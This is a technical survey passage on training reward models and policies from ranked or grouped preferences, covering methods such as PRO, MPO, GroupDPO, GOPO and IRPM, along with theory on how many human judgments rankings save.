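Under a lexicographic rule, no improvement on a lower criterion can make up for a loss on a higher one. The legal rule puts answer behaviour first, so when the passages contain the answer, a response that attempts an answer and contradicts them outranks one that declines. Yet Franzone and colleagues argue that in law it is often better to refuse than to give a confident but unsupported answer. In a larger set of contexts that contained the answer, about a fifth of the attempts fell short on at least one of the other three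 criteria. Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that other rules might strike a different balance.

A continuous criterion makes the problem worse, because outputs almost never tie on it. If the re-ranking method compared exact lengths, a correct answer of 449 tokens would rank above one of 450 even if the longer one were much better, and the reward model would almost never affect the ranking.

Bins, thresholds and margins all deal with this by treating small differences as ties, but each has a cost:

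- **Bins** create arbitrary boundaries. With bins of 200 tokens, answers of 199 and 201 tokens fall on different sides of a boundary, so the shorter one wins regardless of its score, while answers of 201 and 399 tokens count as equally long. Wider bins have fewer boundaries but ignore larger differences. With bins of 2,048 tokens, one answer can be almost twice as long as another, at 4,000 tokens instead of 2,100, and still tie with it.
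- **A threshold** has the same problem at a single point. With ALARM's threshold at 0.6, a response with a general score of 0.59 gets no credit for accuracy, while one at 0.61 does. The general score is itself an estimate, so an error of 0.02 can decide which rule applies.
- **Margins** between pairs, as in HERON, avoid fixed boundaries but can create cycles.

Ties within a margin aren't transitive, as with LiRE's simulated annotator, and a second criterion can turn them into a cycle. Suppose the first criterion has a margin of 10 and the second a margin of 3:

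| Output | First criterion | Second criterion |
|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 1 |
| Y | 94 | 5 |
| Z | 88 | 9 |

X and Y tie on the first criterion, and Y wins on the second. Z beats Y in the same way. But X and Z are 12 apart on the first criterion, so X beats Z, which completes the cycle. Grouping first-criterion scores into bins would avoid this. If 90 to 100 were one bin and 80 to 89 the next, the order would be Y, X, Z.

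HERON's labels therefore don't always form ordered groups, and its reward model has to average out the contradictions, as any flat model does. For signals of nearly equal importance, Bukharin and colleagues suggest randomly swapping their order for some of the pairs. The labels would then conflict as they do when annotators disagree, and the reward model would learn a trade-off between the signals, which strict priority had ruled out.

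### Levels within a task

A hierarchy can also follow the structure of a long task. An AI agent may take dozens of actions before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. Comparing two whole attempts gives a reliable signal but doesn't show which actions mattered. Comparing single actions shows this more precisely, but estimates of each action's value are noisy.

*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) adds a level in between. Its method, Hierarchical Preference Learning, divides an attempt into "action groups", which are runs of consecutive actions that make up a subtask, such as walking to a fridge, opening it and taking out an apple. Unlike ordered groups of outputs, action groups are parts of a single output.

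The method builds preference pairs at three levels, always preferring an expert demonstration to the agent's own behaviour:

- Whole attempts: the expert's full attempt against a less successful one by the agent.
- Action groups: the expert's actions for one subtask against the same number of actions by the agent from the same starting point.
- Steps: the rest of the expert's attempt from a given step against the agent's own continuation from that step.

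Training adds a DPO loss for each level to a loss for imitating the expert. No level takes priority over another, so the objective doesn't resemble a lexicographic rule or a group-level constraint. The pairs involve no human judgments, because GPT-4o produced the demonstrations.

To estimate how good an action group is, the program runs the agent from that point to the end of the task five times and averages the results. Training on the action-group pairs follows a curriculum that starts with short groups where the expert is clearly better, then adds pairs that are somewhat longer or closer in quality, and finally uses all the pairs.

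The researchers tested the method on household tasks in a text-based simulator, online shopping and database queries. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 67.3, compared with 63.8 for the best method that used only one level. About three quarters of that gain came from the household tasks. The ablations suggest where the improvement comes from:

| Version of the method (7-billion-parameter model) | Average score |
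|---|---|
| Action groups chosen by GPT-4o | 67.3 |
| Boundaries where the agent is uncertain | 66.9 |
| Groups of three steps each | 66.3 |
| Three equal parts | 65.2 |
| *Separate curriculum test:* full curriculum | 67.8 |
| *Separate curriculum test:* no curriculum | 65.3 |

Even cutting each attempt into equal thirds beats the best single-level method by 1.4 points, so an intermediate level seems to help even without a sensible division into subtasks. The order of training matters about as much as where the cuts fall. When Gao and colleagues removed one loss at a time, performance dropped most without the action-group loss. Part of the advantage over single-level methods may come from more preference pairs, because those methods don't train on the action-group data.

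*Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) reports a similar benefit for reasoning. Its model works at a high level and a detailed level, and the high-level text is 10–20% as long as the detailed text. Using both levels gave an average score of 58.7, compared with 55.7 for the detailed level alone.

Prompts with several instructions raise a related problem, because a single judgment of the whole response doesn't show which instructions it followed. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Level Aware Preference Learning* that ordinary RLHF leaves models poor at following such prompts, and that the usual remedies depend on costly human annotation or on stronger language models that may introduce their own biases. Counting how many instructions each response follows would produce ordered groups, but it would treat all instructions as equally important,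 so a response that ignores the main request would tie with one that misses a formatting detail. Someone would still have to rank the instructions, perhaps separately for every prompt.

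## How are group rankings used to train the policy?

Besides training a reward model, group rankings can train the policy more directly, in two main ways. The first is to train the policy on the ranked outputs themselves, without a separate reward model. The second is to have the policy produce several outputs per prompt during training and use each output's rank as its reward. Most of the studies below take their preferences from a reward model, an answer checker or another language model, so they are evidence of how well a policy learns from groups, but much weaker evidence about reducing the number of human judgments needed.

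### From pairs to sets, without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the fact that the best policy under the drift penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\tau}$ and then rescales. Working backwards from this, one can read a score for each response off the policy's own probabilities,

$$u(y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

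apart from a constant for each prompt, which cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. DPO puts these implied scores into the Bradley-Terry loss, $-\log\sigma(u_{\text{chosen}} - u_{\text{rejected}})$, and trains the policy on it directly.

Suppose $\tau = 1$ and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. The gap in implied scores is $\log 4$, which corresponds to a preference probability of 0.8. But the gap would be the same if training had made the chosen response half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely. DPO can therefore lower its loss while making the chosen response less likely, which becomes important with larger groups.

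*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (PRO; Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) was an early extension from pairs to rankings. It applies a loss of the Plackett-Luce form directly to the policy. A response's score is the average log-probability that the policy gives its tokens, with no reference to the starting model. PRO also trains the policy to imitate the top response.

Their data began as pairs of conversations that people had compared. To make longer lists, they added responses from other language models and had a reward model sort the results. A different reward model then graded the trained policies:

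| Training data | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs judged by people | 52.75 | 55.35 |
| Lists of three, with a response from Alpaca | 59.27 | 58.72 |
| Lists of three, with a response from ChatGPT | 64.10 | 67.97 |

With only two responses, PRO is a pairwise method, so its lead in the first row can't come from ranking. The lead disappears in the second row and returns in the third. A more direct test keeps only the first term of the ranking loss, which favours the best response and ignores the order of the other two. This lowered PRO's score by 0.6 points with Alpaca's responses and 0.2 with ChatGPT's. Better responses seem to have mattered much more, since imitating the top response scored 48.83 on the original pairs and 63.83 once ChatGPT's responses were available.

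Many datasets don't contain a full ranking. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization* (MPO), need only a preferred set $Y^+$ and a rejected set $Y^-$. Imagine drawing one response from the combined pool, where each response's chance is proportional to $e^{u(y)}$. MPO raises the probability that this response comes from the preferred set:

$$P(Y^+ \succ Y^-) = \frac{\sum_{y \in Y^+} e^{u(y)}}{\sum_{y \in Y^+ \cup Y^-} e^{u(y)}}$$

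The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. With one response in each set, it is the DPO loss.

Like a comparison of averages, the formula is much less strict than the group-level constraint. In the earlier example, the preferred responses score 3 and 0, and both rejected responses score 1. The formula gives a probability of 0.80, and raising the 3 to 5 increases it to 0.96, even though the 0 is still below the rejected scores.

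Gupta and colleagues tested MPO on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, and reported win rates corrected for answer length. In the first setting, the training responses came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset graded by an AI system. Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B both had win rates of 18.4% when trained with MPO, compared with 16.6% and 16.9% when trained with DPO. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, the two methods scored within half a point of each other.

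In the second setting, the policy wrote five responses to each prompt, and a reward model's scores determined the best two and the worst two. MPO reached 49.0% with Llama-3-8B, compared with 40.3% for DPO. But Gupta and colleagues copied the DPO figure from another paper, so differences in the training data or reward model may explain part of the gap. With Mistral-7B, the difference was only 1.4 points. A weighted version of MPO, which gives more influence to responses whose scores are far from the prompt's average, raised the Llama result to 52.1%.

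They also found that MPO with 25% of the training data beat DPO with 50%, and concluded that several responses to fewer prompts are more useful than fewer responses to many prompts. This is close to a claim about sample efficiency, but the labels were automated. It also doesn't show that people would need to make fewer comparisons, since someone or something still has to sort the extra responses into sets.

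### Fitting a large group into memory

A set loss is difficult to compute for large groups because it can require more memory than a GPU has. To update a neural network, the training program stores the intermediate results for each response until it has calculated how strongly to push that response's score up or down. In a set loss, the strength of the push depends on the scores of the other responses, so the straightforward method processes the whole group together and stores all the intermediate results at once.

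Splitting the group into pairs avoids this problem but takes longer. Eight preferred and eight rejected responses make 64 pairs, so the network has to process each response eight times.

Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *GroupDPO*, solve the memory problem by going through the responses twice:

1. The policy processes every response without storing intermediate results. This gives the implied scores $u_i$.
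2. The program calculates a coefficient for each response, $c_i = \partial L/\partial u_i$, which is the rate at which the group loss changes with that response's score.
3. Holding the coefficients fixed, the program processes the responses again, one at a time if necessary, and updates the policy using $\sum_i c_i u_i$ as the loss.

By the chain rule, the gradient equals that of the original loss. Peak memory then barely depends on group size, but training requires an extra pass through the network.

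The coefficients also show how set losses differ. Leng and colleagues compare four of them. For the earlier example, with preferred responses at 3 and 0 and both rejected responses at 1, the coefficients work out as follows (signs omitted):

| Loss | What it compares | Upward push on the 3 | Upward push on the 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | The average scores of the two sets | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| MPO | The preferred set's share of the pool | 0.20 | 0.01 |
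| Softmax | Each preferred response with all the rejected ones together | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| All-Pairs | Every preferred response with every rejected one | 0.06 | 0.37 |

MPO acts almost entirely on the response that is already ahead. Margin pushes both responses equally, which is the same weakness described earlier for average constraints in reward models. Softmax and All-Pairs concentrate on the response that is out of place in the ranking.

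Leng and colleagues nevertheless found that policies trained with the four losses performed about equally well. This may be because they add a term to each loss that raises the probability of every preferred response, including those the set loss mostly ignores. The term also counters the problem with DPO described above. Without it, the implied scores of preferred responses fell substantially under all four losses, and several runs collapsed after early gains.

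In the comparison with DPO, a reward model ranked the responses for three of the policies, and the top and bottom halves became the two sets. For the fourth, an answer checker separated correct from incorrect solutions to maths problems. The figures are average benchmark scores:

| Policy | Source of preferences | DPO | Range of the four set losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | Reward model | 32.8 | 31.8–32.8 |
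| OLMo 3, 7 billion | Reward model | 48.5 | 50.9–52.0 |
| OLMo 3.1, 32 billion | Reward model | 56.5 | 57.5–59.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion (maths only) | Answer checker | 45.7 | 46.6–47.6 |

With Gemma, DPO ties for the best result, although Leng and colleagues describe the advantage of groups as consistent. With the 32-billion-parameter model, most of the gain is in mathematics, where the set losses scored 57.7 to 59.8 and DPO scored 52.8. On the other tasks, three of the four set losses did slightly worse than DPO.

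The baseline is also fairly weak, because DPO trained on one random pair per prompt while the set losses used up to 16 responses. Using the best and worst responses as the pair narrowed the gap. Leng and colleagues prove that a random pair gives the same gradient as All-Pairs on average, but with more noise. The benefit of All-Pairs is therefore that it makes training on existing labels less noisy. With the 7-billion-parameter model, eight responses per prompt gave most of that benefit, and 16 added little.

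### Turning ranks into rewards

The second approach keeps reinforcement learning. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and calculates an advantage for each one, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers that response's probability. The advantage is the response's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The relative sizes of the gaps between rewards therefore affect the policy, even when the reward model learned only from which response won each comparison.

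A different team from the one behind LiRE, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), discards those sizes in *GOPO*. A reward model still scores the responses, but GOPO uses only their order. The best of $G$ responses gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them:

$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4\,(\text{rank}_i - 1)}{G-1}$$

For five responses, the two methods can give very different results:

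| Reward score | GRPO advantage | GOPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 5.2 | −0.40 | 1 |
| 5.1 | −0.47 | 0 |
| 5.0 | −0.53 | −1 |
| 4.9 | −0.59 | −2 |

GRPO discourages the last four responses by similar amounts. GOPO encourages the second and strongly discourages the fifth, although their scores differ by only 0.3. GOPO therefore extracts more information if the reward model can reliably distinguish such responses, but magnifies noise if it can't. Ordered groups would allow a compromise, because responses within the margin of error could share a rank. The re-ranking by correctness and length in the previous section also replaces raw scores with positions, but it uses several criteria to determine them.

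The experiments compare GOPO with GRPO, not with pairwise training, using models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and eight responses per prompt. GPT-5, used as the judge, preferred GOPO's summaries to GRPO's for the largest model 52% to 61% of the time, depending on the training step and how randomly the policy sampled words. For chat, the range was 46% to 59%. GOPO also matched GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

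Some of that speed may come from larger updates. Choi, Saha and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the random part of GOPO's gradient has a mean squared size $\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$ times that of GRPO's. For a group of $G = 8$ responses, the factor is about 1.7, similar to raising the learning rate by about 30%. They also observe that GOPO's policies drift from the starting model more quickly. Rescaling GOPO's advantages to the same overall size as GRPO's would help separate the effect of ranking from that of larger updates.

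### Ranking only the correct answers

In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) use ordered groups with ties. They study questions that combine text and images, for which an answer checker can verify the final answer but not the reasoning. A response can derive one number, state another, and still earn full reward if the stated number is correct.

Their groupwise ranking reward sends the correct responses to a language model, which reads them together and sorts them into groups by the quality of their reasoning. A response's raw score is the share of the other correct responses that it beats, with each tie counting as half. If the judge's order is A, then {B, C}, then D, the raw scores are:

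- A beats three of three, for a score of 1.
- B and C each beat one and tie with one, for a score of 0.5.
- D beats none, for a score of 0.

Subtracting the average of 0.5 leaves 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. The method adds these to the answer checker's reward of 1, giving totals of 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. An incorrect response gets 0. The adjustment is never below −0.5, so every correct response gets a higher reward than every incorrect one. This satisfies a group-level constraint between correct and incorrect answers, and the adjustments divide the correct answers into further groups.

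Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model and measured how often it gave a correct answer with reasoning consistent with that answer. Another language model judged consistency. The rate was 47.4% with the answer checker alone, 52.3% when a judge also scored each response separately, and 54.7% with the groupwise ranking. Accuracy alone rose less, from 53.6% to 55.9%.

They also tested whether the rewards were stable by judging the same responses four times. The average variance of the rewards was 0.026 with separate scoring and 0.016 with groupwise ranking. This supports the idea that a judge is more consistent when it can compare responses side by side, but they did not include a pairwise judge in the comparison. Part of the reduction may also come from incorrect responses, which always get a ranking adjustment of zero. Including them in the average would lower the variance however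 consistent the judge was.

### Groups of scores for the same response

In *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the policy being trained is a judge, a language model that reads one response, writes a critique and gives a score. Each group contains repeated evaluations of a single response. The preferences come from people, through about 21,000 pairs from the HelpSteer3 dataset that remained after the researchers removed very long pairs and those with only a weak preference.

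For each pair, the judge evaluates the chosen and rejected responses four times each. In the best-performing version, an evaluation of the chosen response earns +1 if its score is above the rejected response's average, and −1 otherwise. An evaluation of the rejected response earns +1 if its score is below the chosen response's average. For pairs with the strongest human preference, the gap between the score and the other response's average must be one point larger to earn +1.

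Suppose the chosen response gets scores of 8, 7, 5 and 8, averaging 7, and the rejected response gets 6, 4, 7 and 5, averaging 5.5. If no extra margin applies, the evaluation that gave the chosen response a 5 gets a reward of −1, and so does the one that gave the rejected response a 7. The other six get +1. GRPO then makes the critiques and scores that earned +1 more likely.

A 32-billion-parameter judge trained this way averaged 77.1% on two reward model benchmarks. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the same pairs from the same base model scored 71.6%, and a judge that compares two responses directly scored 77.7%. The written critiques probably explain some of the lead over Bradley-Terry, since removing them lowered IRPM's average by 2.4 points in a test with a smaller model.

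The finished judge can then train another policy. Because it scores responses one at a time, it needs eight evaluations for eight responses, while one of the pairwise judges in the experiment needed 32 comparisons. With IRPM's scores as rewards, a 7-billion-parameter policy improved from 47.9% to 54.0% on a set of knowledge and reasoning questions. Averaging four evaluations of each response raised this to 56.6%, higher than with either pairwise judge. Scoring responses individually reduces computation, but Song, Xie and colleagues don't test how few human preferences would be enough.

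### Why the spacing of rewards matters

Song, Xie and colleagues also tried rewarding the judge for the size of the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses. They calculated the reward for each evaluation by applying the logistic function to the difference between its score and each score in the other group. In the example above, a score of 8 for the chosen response receives a reward of 0.89, and a score of 10 would receive 0.98. Training collapsed, and the judge's scores for the same response spread further and further apart.

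They attribute the collapse to an interaction between the gap reward and GRPO. Once every evaluation puts the two responses in the right order, the simple +1 or −1 rule gives every evaluation the same reward, so there are no differences left to reinforce. The gap reward still favours more extreme scores. The remaining differences in reward may be tiny, but GRPO divides them by their standard deviation, which scales them back up, so each update can push the scores further towards the extremes.

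Preference strength can still be useful. The extra point that IRPM requires for strong preferences improved an 8-billion-parameter judge by 1.1 points. Unlike the gap reward, this requirement sets a fixed target, so an evaluation that has reached it gains nothing from a more extreme score.

Fixed rewards for each group avoid runaway gaps, but someone has to choose their spacing, and that choice can affect the results. *OrdMoE* (2025), for example, takes its preferences from the model itself, which uses a router to send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The method groups the experts by the router's scores, generates a response with each group and assumes that higher-scoring groups produce better responses. Changing the spacing of the group rewards changed its results, even though the order of the groups stayed the same.

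A calculation with GRPO shows how this can happen. Take the six responses from the earlier example, with A above {B, C} above {D, E, F}, and suppose all six are correct. The table applies three of the reward rules that Jia and colleagues tested, counting the groups as ranks 1, 2 and 3:

| Rule | Rewards for the three groups | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Share of other responses beaten, ties counting half | 1, 0.7, 0.2 | 1.58, 0.63, −0.95 |
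| Even spacing between groups | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1.79, 0.45, −0.89 |
| One divided by the rank, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 1, 0.25, 0 | 2.12, 0, −0.71 |

The first rule clearly encourages B and C, while the third neither encourages nor discourages them. With only two groups, the choice of rule would make no difference, because GRPO's calculation removes the zero point and scale of the rewards. With three or more groups, the policy update depends on the relative spacing of the rewards as well as the order of the groups.

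In Jia and colleagues' experiments, the choice of rule had a modest effect. The rate of correct answers with consistent reasoning ranged from 53.2% to 54.7% across four rules, compared with 52.3% when responses were scored separately. They conclude that comparing responses as a group matters more than the exact rule. Still, the 1.5-point spread is more than half of the best rule's 2.4-point advantage over separate scoring, so testing only one spacing could give a noticeably high or low estimate of the value of ranking.

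## In theory, how many human judgments can group structure save?

An annotator can sort eight outputs in at most 17 judgments, and the sorted list labels 28 pairs. The feedback efficiency is therefore about 1.6 labelled pairs per judgment. Sample efficiency depends on how good a reward model those 17 judgments produce, so a method can raise feedback efficiency without improving sample efficiency.

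### What derived pairs add

Without ties, eight outputs have 8! = 40,320 possible orders. Each better-or-worse answer carries at most one bit of information, enough to halve the number of possible orders. Identifying one order takes $\log_2 40{,}320$, or about 15.3 bits, so no procedure can guarantee finding it in fewer than 16 judgments. If the annotator makes no mistakes, binary insertion finds it in at most 17. The finished order gives a label for each of the 28 pairs, but together these labels contain only 15.3 bits because they all follow from the annotator's answers.

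Whether this saves judgments depends on the alternative. Judging all 28 pairs would take at least 11 more judgments and reveal nothing extra if the answers were error-free. But 17 judgments on separate pairs would cover 34 outputs and could carry up to 17 bits, slightly more than the ranked list of eight. The same argument holds when ties are allowed, though the numbers change. There are 545,835 ways to sort eight outputs into ordered groups, or 19.1 bits, and an answer with three options carries up to 1.58 bits.

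Derived labels can be as accurate as direct judgments, although they aren't independent evidence. Suppose outputs A, B and C score in descending order, each one point above the next on the Bradley-Terry scale, and an annotator compares A with B and B with C. The chance that the annotator prefers A to B and B to C is 0.53, and the chance of the two opposite answers is 0.07. Any other combination leaves A and C unranked. When a label can be derived, it therefore favours A over C 88% of the time, the same rate as a direct judgment.

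If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the probability of the data depends only on the answers the annotator gave. With enough data, a maximum-likelihood fit to those answers is as precise as any method can be, and adding derived pairs counts some answers more than once. The same principle explains why, in Zhu and colleagues' analysis, fitting a whole ranking eventually beats splitting it into pairs. Derived pairs can therefore help only in less ideal conditions, such as when judgments are few, training is short or the reward model can't fit every answer.

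Suppose a reward model scores outputs by multiplying a single feature by a weight, and the feature is 2 for A, 3 for B and 0 for C. The annotator prefers A to B, which requires a negative weight, and B to C, which requires a positive one. The best fit to both preferences is a weight of about 0.45. Adding the derived pair "A over C" raises it to 0.73, so the model favours higher feature values more strongly and fits the preference for A over B less well. This improves the model if that preference was a mistake and makes it worse if it was genuine.

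### What to count as the cost

Efficiency also depends on whether one counts judgments or annotation time. Suppose a dataset of 12 separate pairs and a sorted list of eight outputs, which took 17 judgments, lead to equally good reward models. Reading an output takes a minute, and choosing between two takes ten seconds. If each output is read only once, the pairs take 26 minutes and the list takes about 11, even though the list needs more judgments, because the pairs contain 24 outputs to read instead of eight.

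| Cost | 12 separate pairs | Sorted list of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 12 | 17 |
| Distinct outputs read | 24 | 8 |
| Minutes, if the annotator remembers earlier outputs | 26 | 11 |
| Minutes, if the annotator rereads both outputs each time | 26 | 37 |

The separate pairs require fewer judgments than the list, but annotators must read more outputs. Which takes less time depends on the annotators' memory and the difficulty of the questions. Difficulty may be why sorting reduced the time Jang and colleagues' technicians spent by a smaller percentage than the number of comparisons they made.

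Most of the theorems below count rounds. In one round, the annotator sees a set of outputs and gives one answer about it, so judging a pair and ranking nine outputs each count as one round.

### Picking the best or ranking the set

Asking for the best of $k$ outputs creates a simple pair of ordered groups, with the winner above all the rest. That gives $k-1$ labelled pairs from one answer, but Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, prove that it hardly speeds up learning. Their task is to search $n$ outputs for one that is nearly the best, meaning that it would beat the best one with probability above $\tfrac12 - \epsilon$. The program chooses each set in the light of earlier answers and may fail with probability at most $\delta$. With pairs, this takes on the order of

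$$\frac{n}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

rounds. If the annotator names only the winner, larger sets need the same order of rounds. If the annotator instead ranks the top $m$ outputs in each set, the requirement falls by a factor of $m$, and Saha and Gopalan give algorithms that achieve this up to logarithmic factors. They find the same pattern for ranking all $n$ outputs in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018).

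Their explanation is that competition cancels the benefit of a larger set. More outputs are compared at once, but each wins less often. Fisher information, which measures how precisely an answer determines the scores, shows the size of this effect. The number of answers needed to reach a given precision is inversely proportional to the information in each. If output $i$ wins with probability $p_i$, one choice contains a total of $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$. For $k$ equally good outputs this is $1 - 1/k$, which is 0.5 for a pair and never reaches 1, so even a very large set provides less than twice the information of a pair.

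Under Plackett-Luce, a full ranking is a series of such choices, so its information adds up to

$$k - \left(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k\right)$$

The next table applies these formulas to nine equally good outputs, measured in judged pairs. The last column assumes that the annotator mentally compares outputs in pairs, which takes at least 8 comparisons to find the best output and at least 19 to sort all nine.

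| Annotator's task | Labelled pairs | Information per round | Per output read | Per mental comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge one pair | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pick the best of nine | 8 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Rank all nine | 36 | 12.3 | 2.7 | 0.65 |

One round of ranking nine outputs is worth about 12 separate judgments, but each mental comparison made during the ranking is worth less than one. Ranking therefore saves effort mainly when reading the outputs takes longer than deciding between them.

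A list built from pairwise judgments has no such advantage per round. For equally good outputs, 17 judgments give as much information as 17 separate pairs, regardless of how many further pairs they imply. When the score is a weighted sum of features, the information is also narrower, because comparisons among eight outputs can reveal at most seven independent combinations of the weights, while 17 separate pairs can reveal 17.

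### Error bounds for longer rankings

Zhu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and that annotators rank $K$ responses per prompt according to Plackett-Luce. Their bound on the reward model's error after $n$ rankings is of order $K^2\sqrt{d/n}$ when the model is fitted to whole rankings, and $\sqrt{d/n}$, with no separate factor of $K$, when the rankings are split into pairs. Neither bound improves with longer rankings, and the first gets worse, though Zhu and colleagues think the $K^2$ probably comes from a loose proof. In their simulations with three features and up to 500 rankings, fitting whole rankings gave a smaller error than splitting them into pairs, and the gap was larger with nine responses per prompt than with four.

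Zhu and colleagues also show that collecting more judgments doesn't guarantee a good policy. In one example with four possible responses, a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the reward model learns from. The shortfall shrinks if the program lowers the scores of responses that the data cover poorly. They think the drift penalty in RLHF serves a similar purpose. Poor coverage is a particular concern for long sorted lists, which concentrate judgments on fewer outputs.

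*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) compares several earlier guarantees and finds that none improves as annotators rank more options. One is from *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024), which looks for the most informative sets of outputs to show annotators. This search is hard because 100 outputs contain over 75 million sets of five. According to Lee and colleagues, the 2024 paper's error bound grows with $K^3$, where $K$ is the number of options in each set.

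These are upper bounds on the error, so they can grow even when the actual error falls. An annotator's choice gives little information when one output is almost certain to win. The earlier proofs allowed for this worst case throughout, which multiplied the bound by a factor exponential in $B$, the maximum size of the reward weights. They also included factors that grew with $K$ and outweighed the benefit of the extra comparisons.

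Lee and colleagues' algorithm, M-AUPO, chooses what the annotator ranks:

1. For each new prompt, it finds the pair of outputs whose comparison it is most uncertain about.
2. It adds outputs one at a time, up to $K$, as long as the set's average uncertainty doesn't fall.
3. The annotator ranks the set, and the program updates the reward weights.

After $T$ rounds, the final policy picks the highest-scoring output for each prompt. With sets of $K$ outputs throughout, its average shortfall from the best possible reward is at most of order

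$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{KT}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a second term that shrinks faster as $T$ grows. The key step in the proof concerns the pair made up of the best output and the one the policy picks. The algorithm chooses sets at least as uncertain, on average, as that pair, so a set of $K$ outputs contains at least about $K$ times the pair's uncertainty. The total uncertainty that rankings can remove during training is limited by the number of features. The pair's own uncertainty therefore has to shrink faster when $K$ is larger. To avoid the exponential factor in the main term, the proof handles the few highly uncertain rounds separately.

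By this bound, reaching a shortfall of $\epsilon$ takes about $d^2/(K\epsilon^2)$ rounds. Doubling the size of each ranking halves the number of rankings needed but leaves the number of outputs read unchanged. Lee and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below the order of $d/(K\sqrt{T})$. This limit is a factor of $\sqrt{K}$ below their upper bound, so a better method might also reduce the number of outputs read.

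The theorem requires known, fixed features, rankings that follow Plackett-Luce and a very large number of rounds. Even in the better of its two versions, the second term is of order $d^2e^{6B}/T$, and the proof assumes $B \geq 1$. If we ignore constants and logarithms, this term would exceed the main one for roughly 20 million rounds with five features, sets of five and $B = 1$. The guarantee therefore doesn't explain why larger sets helped within 200 rounds in simulations with five features.

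Choosing the set well also reduced the shortfall in the simulations. After 200 rounds with sets of five, M-AUPO's shortfall was 0.04 when it fitted whole rankings and 0.02 when it split them into pairs, compared with 0.08 and 0.07 for randomly chosen sets. Larger sets also helped on two datasets of real questions and answers, but a reward model replaced the annotator there. None of these tests shows how well people would rank the sets.

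Splitting rankings into pairs gives the same main term as fitting them whole, but a smaller second term. Lee and colleagues present this as a theoretical explanation for the success of InstructGPT, which also split its rankings into pairs. The result, however, applies to rankings in which every position reflects a new choice by the annotator, not to pairs that a program derives from a chain of separate judgments.

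### How dependence weakens SeqRank's guarantee

Hwang and colleagues do analyse derived pairs, on the assumption that annotators make no errors. Their theorem bounds how much worse a reward model can do on new pairs than on its training pairs. If the data contain $S$ pairs, and each depends on at most $\Delta$ others, the difference is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta+1}{S}}$$

If the pairs are independent, $\Delta$ is zero and the bound falls as $1/\sqrt{S}$. Dependence reduces the effective number of pairs to $S/(\Delta+1)$. Even when every answer is correct, the data depend on which outputs happen to be included. If an unusual output becomes the best so far in root comparison, it appears in pair after pair, so its peculiarities don't average out.

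Hwang and colleagues also bound $\Delta$ for each of their two rules. The following figures apply their formulas to 100 judgments, with average pair counts and bounds on $\Delta$ that hold with 95% probability:

| Procedure | Labelled pairs | Bound on $\Delta$ | Effective number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Sequential comparison | 139 | about 10 | 13 |
| Root comparison | 192 | 194 | 1 |

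The bound for root comparison exceeds the number of pairs, so the whole batch in effect counts as a single observation. This is a worst case, and 192 real pairs would contain much more information. The table shows that this theorem can't establish that derived pairs save judgments. It doesn't rank the methods' actual errors, because the other constants in the theorem also depend on how many outputs the annotator compares.

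Hwang and colleagues compare how fast the bounds shrink over $T$ training iterations when each iteration compares a fixed number of outputs. Ignoring constants such as those in the table, the rate is $\sqrt{\ln T/T}$ for both separate pairs and root comparison, and $\sqrt{(\ln T)^2/T}$ for sequential comparison. The slower rate for sequential comparison is probably an artefact of the proof, because fixing the number of outputs also fixes the number of pairs, which limits how many other pairs any pair can depend on.

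They nevertheless conclude that root comparison is better in theory, because the error on its training data falls faster. Their argument is that more labelled pairs allow more training updates. But a flat model could get the same number of updates by going through its pairs again, without any more human judgments. Hwang and colleagues hope to find a tighter bound, and they rest much of their case on experiments, which the next section covers. (The section on language models discusses a separate bound for preference data arranged as a tree.)

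### Tired annotators and wrong models

All these theorems assume that every judgment or ranking is equally demanding, but people find some procedures more demanding than others. Hwang and colleagues asked participants to rate the three procedures from 1 to 5, with higher scores for greater satisfaction and less stress. Separate pairs averaged 2.20, sequential comparison 3.00 and root comparison 3.93. Root comparison may therefore be useful partly because people can keep judging for longer, which a count of judgments doesn't measure.

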